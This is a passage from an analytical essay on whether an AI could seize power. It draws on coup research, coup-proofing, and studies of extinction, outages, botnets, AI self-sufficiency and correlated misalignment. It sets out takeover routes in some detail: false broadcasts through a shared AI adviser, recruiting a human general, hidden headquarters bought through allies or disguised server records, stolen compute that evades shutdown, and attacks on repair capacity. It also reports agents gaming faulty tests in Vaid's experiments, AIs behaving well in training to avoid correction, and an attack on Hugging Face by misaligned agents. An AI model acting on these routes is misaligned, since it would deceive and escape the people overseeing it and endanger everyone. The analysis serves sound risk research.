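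In an interview in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh says that officers mainly want to avoid a civil war or a fight with fellow soldiers, so they look for the side that is going to win. A competent plotter therefore announces that the whole military already supports the coup and that resistance is futile because, Singh says, "if you can convince people that's the case, it becomes the case."

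A simple model shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose that joining a coup that fails would cost an officer L, and opposing one that succeeds would cost M. An officer who thinks the coup will succeed with probability q does better to join if

q × M > (1 − q) × L, which means q > L ÷ (L + M)

If joining a failed coup is three times as bad for an officer as opposing a successful one, the officer joins only when they think the coup has more than a 75% chance of success. If every officer faces the same consequences and has the same information, a broadcast that raises their estimate from 70% to 80% leads them all to join, even though none of them has changed their opinion of the government.

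In the 20-system model, needing to breach ten systems gave good protection unless the systems could fail together. Army units can fail together because their commanders share a belief. A coup may need dozens of units to cooperate, but the plotters don't have to win them over one at a time.

This is why plotters try so hard to seize the radio or television station. Singh argues that a broadcast works because everyone hears it at once and knows that everyone else has heard it. An officer who sees a plotter's message on social media can't tell how many others have seen it. Rank matters for a similar reason. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports Singh's finding that coups led by senior generals succeed more often, partly because generals have more influence over what other officers hear.

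The same mechanism can defeat the stronger side. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners deposed President Gorbachev. They had far more force than their opponents, who backed the Russian leader Boris Yeltsin. Yeltsin's side spread the story that many officers and soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, called off their attack on parliament, and soon lost.

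But controlling the broadcaster isn't always enough. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, rebels broadcast from a major television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's iPhone and angry crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. Orbach concludes that monopolising information is next to impossible in a modern country. In December 2025, soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had taken control, but the government was fully back in charge a day later, according to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the messages officers received, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them anyway, according to Singh's research as described in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*.

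Orbach also thinks Singh is wrong to dismiss ideology. In February 1936, junior officers in Japan assassinated political leaders and occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers began to think they would win. Then the emperor, whom even the rebels considered divine, ordered the army to put them down, and after that nobody important could support them. Officers may well follow the side they expect to win, but their existing beliefs affect which side they expect to win.

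### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, found 457 coup attempts in 94 states, of which 227 succeeded, or 49.7%. Most were bloodless. The success rate has stayed about the same since, at 245 out of 491 in the later version of the data that *Coups and regimes* uses. (In August 2026, Powell and Thyne announced that substantial revisions were coming.)

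A success rate of about half is high for a small group trying to take over a state. But it probably overstates the chances of small groups in general, because plotters act when they think the odds are good. Powell and Thyne also leave out plots that the authorities stopped before an attempt began, partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a separate dataset covering 1945 to early 2026, includes them, listing 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them, and neither figure includes plots that nobody discovered.

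The countries in the record are not typical either. Africa and the Americas account for 314 of the 457 coup attempts that Powell and Thyne recorded, while Europe had 12, of which four succeeded. The record therefore contains very little evidence about what would happen in a rich, stable country with a leading AI company.

The biggest difficulty is that Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, whereas an AI takeover has to be permanent. Quinlivan notes that Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Each time, a small part of the state was enough to capture the rest, but most of the plotters soon lost power in the same way. allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab* describes how an elite army unit helped bring Andry Rajoelina to power in 2009 and then forced him out in October 2025.

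If controlling a small part of a state is enough to seize all of it, whoever does so has to stop others from doing the same. An AI might be better at this than a human coup leader, since it wouldn't sleep or grow old, but it would first have to survive the early period, when its opponents were still armed.

### How rulers make coups harder

Hafez al-Asad took power in Syria in a coup in November 1970 and was still in office 29 years later, when Quinlivan wrote about how rulers like him prevent coups. Quinlivan calls their methods "coup-proofing". These rulers put relatives and members of trusted groups in the most sensitive positions, and they create a second military that reports to them through its own chain of command. They also set up several security agencies that watch the army and one another.

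The second military only needs to be strong enough, loyal enough and close enough to the capital to fight any unit that moves against the government, even if it couldn't win a civil war against the army. Saudi Arabia, for instance, stationed its regular army near the borders and put National Guard units between the army and the capital.

Plotters who expect this force to fight need more units on their side, so they have to recruit more people and send more messages that somebody might intercept. Suppose every pair of plotters has to communicate, and each pair has an independent 1% chance of exposing the plot.

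- Five plotters have 10 links, and their plot stays secret with probability 0.99¹⁰ = 90%.
- Twenty plotters have 190 links, and theirs stays secret with probability 0.99¹⁹⁰ = 15%.

Quinlivan adds that better training can make officers less likely to attempt a coup, because they understand how much force they would need. They also tend to make detailed plans, which gives the security agencies more to find.

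Having only one security agency is dangerous. In June 1973, Nazim Kzar, the sole security chief of Iraq's ruling party, almost took power even though his plot was badly organised and had little political support. Iraq then created many agencies with overlapping duties.

A protective force can also become a threat. In 1984, while Asad was recovering from an illness, his brother Rifaat commanded the largest force in Damascus, four brigades that Asad had created to protect the government. Asad brought other loyal units into the city, and the two sides faced each other for over a month until Rifaat backed down. Rifaat could not seize power quickly because Asad had more than one protective force.

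These arrangements make armies worse at fighting wars. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new Soviet T-62 tanks. Egypt gave its tanks to the brigades that led its attack, while Syria kept its tanks with reserve units, including Asad's guard. Syria's first attack therefore went ahead without its best equipment. The guard later seems to have lost many of its tanks in a single attack by two battalions. These arrangements also weaken coordination. Iraq's chief of staff said that the Republican Guard, Iraq's second military, invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

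In a failed coup in Niger on 29 August 2026, soldiers attacked the presidential palace and other sites in the capital, and state television went off the air for just over an hour. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) reports that the presidential guard pushed the rebels back from the palace and retook an air base with Russian help. The rebels were young soldiers who had been fighting jihadists at the front, which allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026) describes as more worrying than a plot by senior officers.

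### Coups with the help of AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state. The report focuses on people who use AI to seize power, mainly company executives, heads of state and military officials, rather than on an AI that seizes power for itself. But much of its argument would also apply to a misaligned AI in the same position.

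Today, anyone staging a coup has to persuade soldiers to cooperate. Forethought thinks mature democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A democracy whose armed forces relied on autonomous weapons would lose this protection.

Forethought adds that a country could be at risk long before it automated its whole military, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions (usually several hundred soldiers each) when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Under the Lanchester model of combat, by contrast, an AI would need at least a quarter of a country's forces, even if it split the human units into nine groups. All units fight in that model, whereas in most coups nearly all of them stay in their barracks. A few battalions of robots might be enough to take a capital, but holding it would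 depend on how everyone else responded.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a coup succeeds without robots. Most of a country's military personnel rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. A group of officers hacks it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Nobody in the military seriously resists. A misaligned adviser could do this without anyone hacking it.

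Singh's account suggests that this might work because the adviser reaches everyone at once, like a radio station, and can also answer each officer's doubts individually. It also suggests that this might fail because the advice is private. An officer who asks the adviser what is happening can't be sure that other officers have received the same answer, unless they all know that everyone uses the same system. A few telephone calls might expose the lie, so the AI would have a much better chance if it also controlled the telephones.

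Some of Forethought's proposed protections resemble coup-proofing. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers and that no single person be able to direct enough AI systems to stage a coup. It warns that separate providers would give little protection if they all used AI from the same company to design their systems. That would be like creating a second military but letting the army's generals choose its officers. The drawbacks may also be similar, since armed forces that keep their AI systems apart may coordinate less well than those that share one.

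AI plotters could find secrecy easier than human ones do, but they might still leave plenty of evidence. Each recruit makes a human conspiracy more fragile because any member might inform the authorities, whereas an AI conspiracy might have few informers. None of the agents that attacked Hugging Face alerted a person, but their messages gave investigators a detailed record.

### Would people accept an AI as they accept a general?

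No coup has tested whether officials and soldiers would obey an AI that openly took power. They would probably be less willing to obey it than to obey human plotters. Orbach explains that both sides in a coup belong to the same nation and want to rule it without a ruinous civil war. The losers usually surrender or flee, because fighting to the death would gain them little. A general who takes power will still need officers, tax collectors and engineers, so most people can expect their lives to go on much as before.

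People might expect an AI to eventually treat its supporters no better than its opponents. If officers believed this, then in the model of the officer's choice, M, the cost of having opposed a coup that succeeds, would be very small. If M were a thirtieth of L, the cost of having joined a coup that fails, an officer would join only if the coup's chance of success was above about 97%. If M were zero, joining would never be the better choice.

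An AI could try to raise M by threatening those who resisted and rewarding those who cooperated. It could also benefit because people in a coordination game may follow a side they dislike. Suppose every officer would rather fight than live under an AI, but each thinks the others have given up. They might all surrender, even though together they could have won. Widespread hatred of AI rule is therefore not enough to prevent it. People also need good reason to believe others will resist, and a reliable way to check whether they are resisting.

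Existing beliefs could help here, as they did in Japan in 1936. In the German officers' plot of July 1944, which Orbach also describes, the conspirators kept telling colleagues that the whole army was with them, but nobody believed them once it was clear that Hitler had survived. If most soldiers are confident that their comrades would never obey an AI, they will be just as hard to convince. That confidence may weaken as they get used to following an AI's advice every day.

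### Acting through people

An AI could avoid the problem by hiding behind a human leader. Foreign governments have done something similar. Powell and Thyne judge that Iran's 1953 coup was unlikely to have happened without the CIA's influence, but they count it as a coup because Iranians carried it out. They exclude the 1979 overthrow of Uganda's Idi Amin because the Tanzanian army removed him. An AI that attacked a state from outside would be more like the Tanzanian army than the Iranian plotters, so the 50% success rate wouldn't apply to it.

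The human leader would have to be someone other officers would follow. Singh made this point about Juan Guaidó, the Venezuelan opposition leader who called for an uprising in 2019 with soldiers standing behind him. The soldiers were of low rank, so their presence did little to help him, and he needed a senior officer at his side. An AI might fake a general's voice or face, but the real general could deny it, and the Turkish case shows that a leader with a telephone can reach the public quickly.

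Recruiting a real general would be more effective. The AI would only have to persuade one ambitious person, who could then win over the others in the usual way. The general might not know that the AI had goals of its own. Forethought thinks that people who staged a coup with AI, unaware that it was deceptively misaligned, might well succeed for a while, until the AI seized power from them.

In this version, people obey a human ruler, and the AI later takes over that obedience. The ruler may help by replacing officials and soldiers with AI systems that seem more loyal, which removes the people who could have resisted. But the AI has to rely on a ruler who can change plans, become suspicious or buy a competing system. Until the AI can govern without human cooperation, the two depend on each other, and the AI's dependence is at least as great.

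### From one state to the world

Even a complete takeover of one state would leave the others free to intervene. Regional forces and the Nigerian Air Force helped defeat the attempt in Benin, according to ADF Magazine, and Russian forces helped in Niger. Neither Benin nor Niger is a major military power. No foreign air force could so easily undo a coup in the United States or China, but an AI that ruled one would still face the other.

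A coup can work inside a state because provincial garrisons take orders from the capital, so whoever controls the capital has some claim on their obedience. This doesn't apply between states. France doesn't take orders from Washington, so a broadcast announcing a new American government would give French officers no reason to surrender and would more likely put them on alert. An AI would have to take other states separately, or dominate them from the one it held.

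Forethought thinks very rapid AI development might make one country far more powerful than all the others, and that a successful coup there could then give those who led it effective control of the rest of the world. It names the United States as the current candidate and China as a possible future one. On this argument, a single state would be a decisive target only if its technological lead were already large enough for it to dominate the rest.

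## Would one act of mass destruction or disruption be enough?

An AI that takes over states one at a time gives the others a chance to react. It might try to avoid this by attacking everyone at once, either with a weapon that kills most of humanity or by stopping the computers people depend on. It would then not need to win over officials and soldiers in each country.

However, destroying something doesn't give an attacker control over it. Killing a billion people doesn't make the other seven billion obey, and a wrecked power grid can't supply the attacker with electricity. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment as separate outcomes. They think how severe the danger is depends partly on whether people can still recover.

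A destructive act is a takeover only if the survivors can't regain control and the AI keeps running. If everyone died and the AI's computers then broke down, that would not be a takeover.

### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* makes the clearest argument in the literature that destruction on the largest scale needs several things to succeed together. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count any catastrophe short of complete extinction.

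They examined three threats.

- Nuclear weapons: the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with them. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- Pathogens: the team could not rule out extinction. But a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
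- Climate manipulation: faster warming of the ordinary kind would not kill everyone, because people could move to cooler places. Mass production of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

The hypothesis therefore held up in one of three tests. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the RAND report at length, the team called climate manipulation "a true extinction threat" but found it unclear what AI would contribute.

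In all three cases, RAND concluded that an AI would need four things together:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and don't notice what is happening
4. the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

Vermeer's team thinks an attempt would fail if any one requirement were missing. That doesn't imply that an AI would have to capture many institutions. Control over physical systems is the only requirement that involves targets, and RAND did not estimate how many the AI would need.

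The four requirements may also be less of a barrier than they seem, because an AI skilled enough to meet one is more likely to meet others. If each had an independent 30% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. But if the three abilities always occurred together and the objective were independent of them, the chance would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone will create an AI that meets all four, perhaps unintentionally.

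RAND also recognised that an attacker could combine methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. An AI might therefore cause extinction without killing everyone directly.

### Is extinction the right test?

One objection to RAND's study is that extinction is the wrong test. People who seize power by force usually show enough strength to make further resistance look pointless, and seldom kill all their opponents. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that had won control could cause extinction later by any means it chose.

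This objection is right that a takeover could require far fewer deaths than extinction. RAND's finding that some people would survive a nuclear war is little comfort if the survivors could never govern themselves again. The study also covers only three threats, and an AI much more intelligent than the researchers might find another.

But the objection assumes that the AI has won control, which mass destruction may not achieve. The bombing of Rotterdam worked because German troops were already in the country and could occupy it, and Dutch officials then kept much of the administration running. An AI that could bomb a city but not occupy it would be in a much weaker position.

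The AI might instead rule by threatening destruction. The threat would work better if the AI could survive carrying it out. An AI that needed human engineers to keep its power on would also be threatening to destroy itself, though people might still give in if they weren't sure it cared about surviving.

Some of RAND's requirements therefore don't apply to a takeover. The AI would not need to want extinction, and it would not need to run its own power stations as long as people kept working for it. Unlike an AI that killed everyone, however, it would need people to keep obeying it.

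The difference between extinction and takeover also affects how to read public estimates of the danger. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The chance of takeover could be higher, because people might live on under an AI's rule, or lower, because an AI might kill everyone and then break down.

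### Keeping AI running without people

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself. It is responding to Yudkowsky's warning that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as if everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". If this happened now, nobody would be left to run the power plants or make spare parts. GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs, last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few companies at each step. Engineers learn much of the work through apprenticeship and experience.

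Chips wearing out is probably the least urgent of these problems. If an AI ran on a tenth of the surviving chips and kept the rest as spares, and each chip lasted six years in use, its supply would last about 60 years. Stored chips can deteriorate too, and the AI would have much less computing power than before, but it could do without a chip factory at first, whereas it would need electricity and repairs from the first day.

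AI Impacts considers several ways round the problem. The AI could work out how to do every job itself, but its survival would then depend on skills it had never tested. If it needed 1,000 separate skills and had an independent 99.9% chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting them all right would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 36.8%. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI running its own power grid or chip factory much more easily than they would notice its hidden goals. Or it could persuade or force people with the right skills to help, but they live all over the world.

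AI Impacts concedes that its argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, because such an AI must survive to pursue them. An AI that didn't care about its own survival might kill everyone anyway.

The requirement may not protect people for long. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers it plausible that within five to ten years a population of AI systems could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. These systems would need to control mines, power plants, factories and the robots to work in them. Cotra later discussed the question with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* She puts the chance of this happening within ten years at more than half, while Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never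 happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanlike robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is software, in which case better AI could soon make existing robots much more capable. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have many touch sensors and heal when cut, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

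Lee also expects practical obstacles to slow the spread of robots even when the technology works. About six years before the conversation, he saw small robots delivering lunches around a university and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere.

The other disagreement is about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI to do much of this work, because it is profitable. She adds that a generally capable AI could do an unfamiliar job badly at first and improve by trial and error. If she is right, the calculation with 1,000 skills underestimates the AI's chances,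 because a first failure would rarely be fatal.

### A pandemic and a small base

Some people who worry about AI takeover think an AI could manage with far less than a replacement for the world economy. On this view, a pandemic would remove most of the opposition. The AI would then need only a small base with some chips, solar panels and a few robots that could scavenge parts and build more robots. Most of the economy provides food, housing, transport and entertainment for people, which an AI would not need. If the electricity grid failed, the AI could rebuild what it needed.

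If such a base were possible, one act might be enough, because there would be no large population left to govern. But the robots and solar panels come from the same industrial economy that the pandemic would destroy. Sceptics expect the robots to stop working within weeks or months without that economy.

A small difference in how well the base repaired itself could decide the outcome. Suppose that 5% of its robots break down each week.

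- If the base can repair or build enough robots each week to replace 6% of its total, the number of robots grows by 68% in a year.
- If it can replace only 4%, the number falls by 41%.

The base can be slow as long as it is growing, but if it is shrinking, it has to improve before it runs out of robots. It would also have to avoid the survivors, because some of them might find it and disconnect its solar panels.

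The AI would therefore need a working base before it released the pandemic, and robots are not yet good enough for that. It would have to build the base without arousing suspicion, or wait for people to automate industry for their own reasons. The pandemic would then be the last of several steps, and the AI could fail at any of the earlier ones.

Human workers could make up for some of the robots' weaknesses. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Cotra suggests that an AI civilisation with millions of robots might need only thousands of people. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because so many small jobs need someone on site, from work in a remote Chilean mine to replacing cables on telephone poles. If he is right, an AI that had killed most of humanity would still have to govern tens of millions of people,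 keeping them alive, obedient and in the right places.

Cotra also thinks AI might not need humanlike robots. Superintelligent systems might direct laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. A very small base is most plausible in this scenario, since the machines would replace most of the supply chain. Lee doubts that intelligence alone would produce such technology quickly and thinks it might take decades. The disagreement is hard to resolve with evidence from today's factories, because the technology would make them unnecessary.

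### What large outages have done

An AI could attack computers instead of people, and large outages give some evidence about what it would gain. On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. The crashes grounded flights and disrupted banks, news outlets, hospitals and government offices around the world (Ortutay 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*).

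Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers by hand. Six days later, CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of the Windows computers running its software were online again.

In mid-November 2026 a network fault at the US Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years, as the Associated Press reported that month in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. The government said it had no evidence of a cyberattack.

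Neither failure transferred control to anyone. An attacker can't give commands to a crashed computer or fly a grounded plane. The leaders of the airlines, hospitals and government offices also kept their authority while their computers were down. They could still phone one another, send staff to make repairs and decide what to restore first.

Accidents are weak evidence about a deliberate attack, though. CrowdStrike helped its customers to recover, whereas an AI could keep attacking. If it disables a share *a* of the working systems each day, and people repair a share *r* of the broken ones, the share out of action settles at

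a ÷ (a + r)

- If people repair 40% of the broken systems a day, the AI must disable 40% of the working ones every day to keep half of them down.
- If the attack also cuts off the electricity and communications that repair crews need, and the repair rate falls to 4%, the same effort keeps 91% down.

An attack on the means of recovery is therefore much more dangerous than one that only stops many computers. It is also more dangerous for the AI, which needs electricity and communications itself. An AI could avoid some of this risk by using an outage only as cover for another move, such as seizing control of armed forces, but it would have to finish that move before people recovered from the outage.

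### Amodei's botnet warning

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described a kind of attack that leaves the computers working. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay in September, after the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months, a group of AI agents as misaligned as those behind that attack but more capable could use a lasting botnet to seize control of the whole internet. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and more later if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

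A botnet is a network of devices that someone has infected and can control remotely. Criminals already run large ones. In March 2026, the US Justice Department announced an operation against four botnets that together had infected more than 3 million devices, according to *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* by the Chinese outlet 字母榜 (2026). Most were cameras, digital video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. Owners could still use their devices while the operators rented them out to other criminals and used them in hundreds of thousands of attacks on other computers.

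A botnet is closer to control than an outage is, because the attacker can direct the devices. But security experts quoted in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) doubted that anyone could take over the whole internet. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called it nearly impossible and very expensive, because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice.

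Others thought the agents could do great harm without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent groups of agents could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, and could have a global effect by compromising only a few widely used software providers. Ortutay adds that schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to fix their software. This is good evidence that agents could cause costly disruption, but it doesn't show that they would gain the authority of the organisations they disrupted.

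The agents would also need somewhere to run. An ordinary botnet costs little to operate because its software is simple, but a camera or a router can't run a leading AI model. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the best models need massive data centres and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told Sabin that AI agents have "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". He said a company that sells access to its model can monitor the agents and cut them off, while agents that run on a freely available model still have to pay for computing power.

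Agents might escape this control by stealing money or computing power. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technology, told Ortutay that an AI could run on a cloud provider's computers by paying for them or by using the account of a customer who didn't notice. The company that built the AI could then no longer turn it off, though the cloud provider still could if it knew which customer to disconnect.

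Hundreds of billions of dollars is less than 1% of what the world produces in a year, so even damage on the scale Amodei feared would not by itself put an AI in charge. Whether people could remove the botnet matters more. If they couldn't, the AI might keep hospitals, banks and power companies under permanent threat and demand concessions from governments. That would give it a great deal of influence, but governments could still refuse. They could also cut power to the data centres where the agents ran, and although this would do them enormous harm, the AI couldn't use millions of hijacked cameras and routers to restore the power.

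## Could many systems fail together without being broken into one by one?

An AI takeover might require control of hundreds of systems, but AI might not have to capture any of them if people had already put it in charge of the factories, the police and the armed forces. The takeover would then depend on whether enough AI systems turned against people at the same time.

### A world that already runs on AI

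In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) described what he considered the most likely path to catastrophe. In his scenario, before anything goes wrong, AI systems design and run factories and data centres, write most code, make most financial trades and would fight any war. Few people understand these activities in detail, so AI systems also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems.

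One badly behaved AI is not much of a threat in this world, because the others would stop or report it. But Christiano thinks that if they all wanted to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed. He doesn't consider this the controversial part of his argument. Even in his optimistic futures, AI systems could take over if they acted together, but people have good reason to be confident that they won't try.

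He expects them to try together because of how people would train them. Like Greenblatt, he thinks rewarding AIs for results could teach them to cheat. People who notice the cheating will correct it, so it reliably earns reward only if nobody can correct it afterwards. Disempowering humanity would be the most extreme way to ensure that. An AI might instead learn some unrelated goal and behave well in training so that its developers don't change it.

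In both cases, no AI benefits from misbehaving while people can still reverse what it does, but all of them may begin to benefit at about the same moment. People might therefore not be warned by a steady rise in the number of misbehaving systems. Correcting small failures could even make the problem worse. An AI that developers penalise for seizing control of a server might learn never to do such things, or it might learn to wait until it can do something too big to reverse. Christiano said it was unclear which lesson training would teach.

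His earlier essay *What failure looks like* (2019) calls the result a "correlated automation failure". It would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would react badly to the shock and make it worse, pushing other systems into conditions their training hadn't covered. The essay also describes a version without a visible catastrophe, in which military leaders issue an order and the automated forces ignore it. The leaders panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same machines.

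Christiano called these outcomes fairly plausible and put their probability at "tens of percent". He also thought that people would probably have been fine if every deep-learning system in the world had turned on them in 2023. They would probably still be fine in late 2026, because people operate nearly all weapons and do nearly all physical work. He is mainly forecasting what people will hand over to AI, and his argument gets stronger with each system they automate.

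### The argument from numbers

A related argument doesn't require AI to be more intelligent than people or to control their weapons. It starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Suppose that a model can do any job that a person can do remotely, that training it takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing power used in training could then run one copy for

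10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

or 317 million copies for a year each. That is about 150 times the number of American troops, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The inputs come from an old and very uncertain forecast for the mid-2030s, and the answer could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. But the copies could also earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more cheaply, so their number could grow quickly. If they all cooperated against people, it wouldn't help that many different companies and governments owned them.

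People who make this argument concede that most of the copies would run in a small number of places, which humans could attack or switch off if the copies' intentions became obvious. The AIs would therefore need at least one protected headquarters, where they could run servers, do research and build robots or weapons without interference.

AIs might get a headquarters in several ways. Human allies, won over by money, threats or promises of good treatment later, could rent the property in their own names. AIs inside a company could use its servers for themselves while making its records show ordinary work. A government might shelter AIs in return for their help. The headquarters might then become too dangerous to attack, as many fairly small countries are today, while people could still argue about its purpose.

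This route is less broad than it appears because the AIs still need a headquarters, meaning a protected place to run. Even if they are at work in every industry, without one they last only as long as people leave the power on. The small rogue deployments that METR thought possible in spring 2026 fell far short of a headquarters. However, people who depended on AI for food, medicine and electricity might hesitate to switch it off, and that hesitation could protect the AIs almost as well as physical defenses would.

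Running only a few copies of AI would not remove the danger either. Most of the world's computing power would then be doing other things, and an escaped AI that got hold of some of it could copy itself with little competition from other AIs.

### How one cause reaches many systems

Copies of one model are the simplest case because they have the same weights. A situation that leads one copy to misbehave will tend to have the same effect on the others, even if they never communicate. Copies sometimes act differently because they receive different instructions and see different things. For example, one copy of Mythos 5 ignored signs that the system it was attacking was real, while other copies usually recognised those signs.

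Different models can also share a flaw if their developers use similar methods or data. Christiano's argument applies even if only the most capable AIs have the flaw, since they would be doing the most important work and checking the other AIs.

Misbehaviour might also spread from one agent to another after training. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* warns that an AI with largely good motives might occasionally adopt a dangerous goal while working, perhaps because someone has given it an unusually ambitious task. Tests before release could easily miss something so rare. But an agent with an ambitious long-term goal has a reason to recruit other agents, and it could do so through the work they read from one another.

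xAI's chatbot Grok provided a mild example when, for a period, it often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Redwood Research thinks the habit spread because Grok was reading posts about it. Redwood considers this kind of spread the most plausible way for AIs to start working consistently against their developers in the near future, but still thinks it quite unlikely with current models, which are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning.

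### Vaid's experiments on cheating

The best experimental evidence on this kind of spread concerns cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. Agents had instructions not to write code that targeted particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Cheating meant targeting the faulty test in order to pass it.

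Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In other experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid varied the number of examples for three models, and a single example had a large effect on all three.

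| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Luna's 44% is far above the 7% for agents working alone, probably because the instructions now included a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In a separate experiment, that sentence by itself led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat.

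Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Agents seem to have learned from the record both that cheating was allowed and how to do it, and a rejection changes only the first.

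Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In each network, one agent was planted to cheat and 64 to be honest. None of the work carried an "accepted" label. Cheating among the other 191 agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, or about 57 agents per network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Some of this cheating was probably not copying, since in another experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail.

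Other results are more reassuring.

- Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted one.
- Warnings from honest agents helped. In the networks, they held cheating to 12% after three rounds. In a smaller experiment with one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after two. But once a cheat had been labelled "accepted", 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.
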